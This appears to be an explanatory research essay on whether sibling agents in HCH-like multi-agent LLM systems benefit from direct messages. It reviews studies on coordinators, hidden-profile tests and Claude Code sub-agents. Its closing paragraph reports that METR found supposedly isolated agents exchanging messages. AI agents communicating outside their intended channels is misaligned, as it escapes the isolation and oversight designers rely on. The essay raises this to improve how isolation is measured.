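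Anthropic estimates that a team uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session if the teammates plan before they act, and that usage grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team. It attributes the higher usage to each teammate's separate context. The estimate compares a team with one session, so it doesn't show how many tokens the direct messages add to what ordinary sub-agents would use.

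### The same models with and without direct messages

To find out what direct messages contribute, researchers need to keep the model and the task the same and change only who can write to whom. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The six sets of tasks covered web search, financial analysis, crafting objects in the game Minecraft, office work, software repairs and work at a computer's command line. With five ways of organising the agents, this gave 260 combinations:

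- A single agent did the whole task.
- Separate agents worked without any messages, and an aggregator joined their outputs without comparing them.
- A coordinator exchanged messages with the agents over several rounds, while the agents couldn't write to each other.
- The agents debated directly, without a coordinator.
- A coordinator directed the agents, who could also send each other some messages.

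Every agent had the same tools and prompts. Kim and colleagues gave a team roughly the same total budget of reasoning tokens as a single agent, on average 4,800 per attempt, so each team member had fewer to use.

| Organisation | Tasks solved | Turns of reasoning | Extra turns | Error spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | – | 1.0 |
| Separate agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
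| Coordinator only | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Direct messages only | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Coordinator and direct messages | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

The comparison closest to the HCH question is between agents that can write only to a coordinator and agents that can also write to each other. On average, letting agents write to each other increased the number of turns by 60%, and the success rate fell by about one percentage point, which could be chance. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8% to 12.4%.

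The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Tasks | Single agent | Coordinator only | Direct messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web search | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Whether the task could be divided mattered far more than how the messages travelled. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news on regulation, another the company's filings, and a third could study the effects on its operations. The coordinator only had to combine their reports. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall of diorite (a kind of stone) in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. When a coordinator ran the task, it gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting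 to a third. The first two jobs didn't require separate agents, since looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could see the inventory.

Direct links also helped most in Minecraft. Agents with a coordinator succeeded 34.6% of the time when they could also write to each other, compared with 28.2% when they could write only to the coordinator. This fits the idea that siblings gain from talking when their steps depend on each other. But both arrangements did much worse than a single agent with the whole task, so it was better not to divide the task.

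The last column of the first table estimates, from the agents' logs, how much extra work failures of coordination caused. By this measure, errors spread much less with a coordinator than with direct messages (4.4 against 7.8). But the share of tasks that failed was nearly the same (53.7% and 52.3%), so whatever the column measures had little effect on the results. The rates of particular mistakes are easier to interpret. Agents ignored something already established at a rate of 8.3% with a coordinator, 11.2% with direct messages and 24.1% when they worked separately, and contradictions followed the same order. Kim and colleagues explain this by the coordinator checking the agents' reasoning before combining it. A parent who forwards labels without opening them would not make that check.

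Several of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The overall success rates for a single agent and for a coordinator match the averages over only four of the six sets of tasks. Over all six, they would be 45.5% and 44.0%. Kim and colleagues also describe the token budgets as equal, but report about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for a single agent as for a coordinator, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens and succeeded about equally often. The "extra turns" don't show how many tokens each used, because they count exchanges of any length. For office work, the combination of a coordinator and direct messages is 1.2% worse than a single agent in one passage but succeeds only 21% of the time in another. The paper may well be right that a coordinator and direct messages perform similarly, but a difference of one or two points in this data means little.

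The paper's best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. Financial analysis, software repairs and Minecraft follow it. Command-line work is an exception, because a single agent solved only 34.4% of the tasks and adding a coordinator lowered this to 27.8%. Office work is a weaker exception, because a single agent already solved 62.9% and agents that messaged each other directly did slightly better. For software repairs and command-line work, each combination had only 20 tasks, so those results are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for having only six sets of tasks, the statistical term behind the rule was no longer reliable, and they call the rule a directional pattern.

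The fixed budget also limits how far the results apply to HCH. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, and concluded that beyond three or four agents, each has too little left for its own reasoning. In HCH, every worker has its own time and context, so a tree of 1,000 workers may spend most of its effort on coordination and still have more left for the problem than one worker does.

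### When each agent sees part of the evidence

In these tests, an agent that missed a message could often find out the same thing for itself, because all the agents had the same tools and could find anything on the web that another had found. This differs from the case in which A has spoken to a witness and B hasn't.

*PACE* (2026), a paper on when teams of language models do better than one model with more time, states the difference in terms of information. Let Y be the right answer, X_shared the evidence that every agent has, and X₁ to X_K the evidence that each of the K agents sees. The quantity

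I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared)

measures how much the agents' own evidence reveals about the answer beyond what they all know. If it is zero, messages can't add information, though they may still help agents to reason. If it is greater than zero, messages can add information, but the agents may fail to make use of it. A test in which everyone has the same evidence therefore can't show that links between siblings are useless.

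To check that an experiment could detect a benefit, *PACE* adapts the hidden profile, a design that the psychologists Stasser and Titus used with people in 1985. Five agents choose between four candidates, scored from 1 to 5 on ten equally important criteria. Every agent sees the same four criteria, which favour the wrong candidate. The other six favour the right one, but each agent sees only two of them.

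For example, suppose the wrong candidate scores 5 on every shared criterion and 2 on the others, while the right candidate scores 2 on every shared criterion and 5 on the others. Each agent sees the wrong candidate ahead by 24 points to 18. Over all ten criteria, the right candidate wins by 38 to 32. If the agents vote without talking, all five choose the wrong candidate.

*PACE* uses this design to compare voting with debate. In that design, a coordinator that asks each agent for its favourite receives five votes for the wrong candidate. If it asks for each candidate's total and adds these up, the wrong candidate wins by 120 to 90, because the shared criteria are counted five times. The coordinator has to ask for the scores on each criterion and count each criterion once. This takes only eight private scores from each agent, or 40 in all, which fit easily into any context. But an agent that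 is confident about its favourite has no obvious reason to list the details, and the coordinator has no obvious reason to request them when all the agents agree.

Direct discussion doesn't reliably solve this problem either. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on how to steer such discussions, cites a review of experiments with people that found that groups talked much more about what everyone knew than about what only one member knew. These groups also chose correctly less often than groups in which every member had all the information. The paper also describes HiddenBench, a test for language models by Li, Naito and Shirado with 65 tasks of this kind. Across 15 models from four families, agents that together had enough information still often agreed on the wrong answer. Larger models and better reasoners weren't reliably better at pooling what they knew.

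So linking siblings does not ensure that they share the facts that matter. *Consilience* argues that somebody has to decide during the discussion whether to ask for missing evidence, resolve a disagreement, challenge an unsupported conclusion or stop. An HCH parent is well placed to do this because it writes the questions and can require every child to answer in the same form. In the example, a parent that asked for a table of scores would do better than five siblings that told each other their favourites.

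These studies don't show whether a coordinator or direct messages would work better when the evidence is split among agents. HiddenBench tests whether groups can pool their evidence, *PACE* compares debate with voting, and Kim and colleagues compare a coordinator with direct messages on tasks where agents can mostly look things up themselves. A test closer to HCH would give siblings different evidence, have one group send everything through a parent and another talk directly, and give every worker the same budget.

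### Agents that are not quite copies

Sub-agents also keep their state, unlike HCH workers, and this affects communication. When two siblings write to the same one of Ought's worker pointers, the conversation splits, but an agent's ID in Claude Code refers to the agent with its whole history. If A and B both write to C about the file format, C receives both requests and can notice if they clash. B can't use the ID to reach C as it was before A wrote.

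They also share files. Anthropic's sub-agents normally start in the same folder as the main conversation, so B can open A's unfinished code and see how it writes the time, without a message from A or the lead. Sub-agents can also keep a folder of notes from one conversation to the next. If a team of such agents gets the appointments program right, this is weak evidence that workers who see only a question could do the same. Developers who want more separation can give a sub-agent its own copy of the code.

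Anthropic reports that its research agents take different routes even with identical prompts, and that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how the sub-agents behave. So B can't rely on a fresh copy of A to find out what A wrote. Many sub-agents aren't copies at all, because they have their own instructions and tools and may run on a cheaper model.

The nearest thing to an HCH copy in Claude Code is a fork, a sub-agent that inherits its parent's instructions, tools, model and entire conversation. Two forks start with the same context, including details the parent would never have thought to put into a question. That removes many of the clashes caused by incomplete instructions. But if one fork later discovers the time zone problem, the other doesn't find out automatically. Forks also can't create further forks, so they can't form a deep tree of exact copies.

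Siblings in weak HCH are isolated by definition, but in a real system their isolation depends on every file, tool and online service that two of them can reach. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. A diagram with no line between two agents shows only what the designers intended, so measuring what isolated siblings can do also requires checking which places both can read and write.
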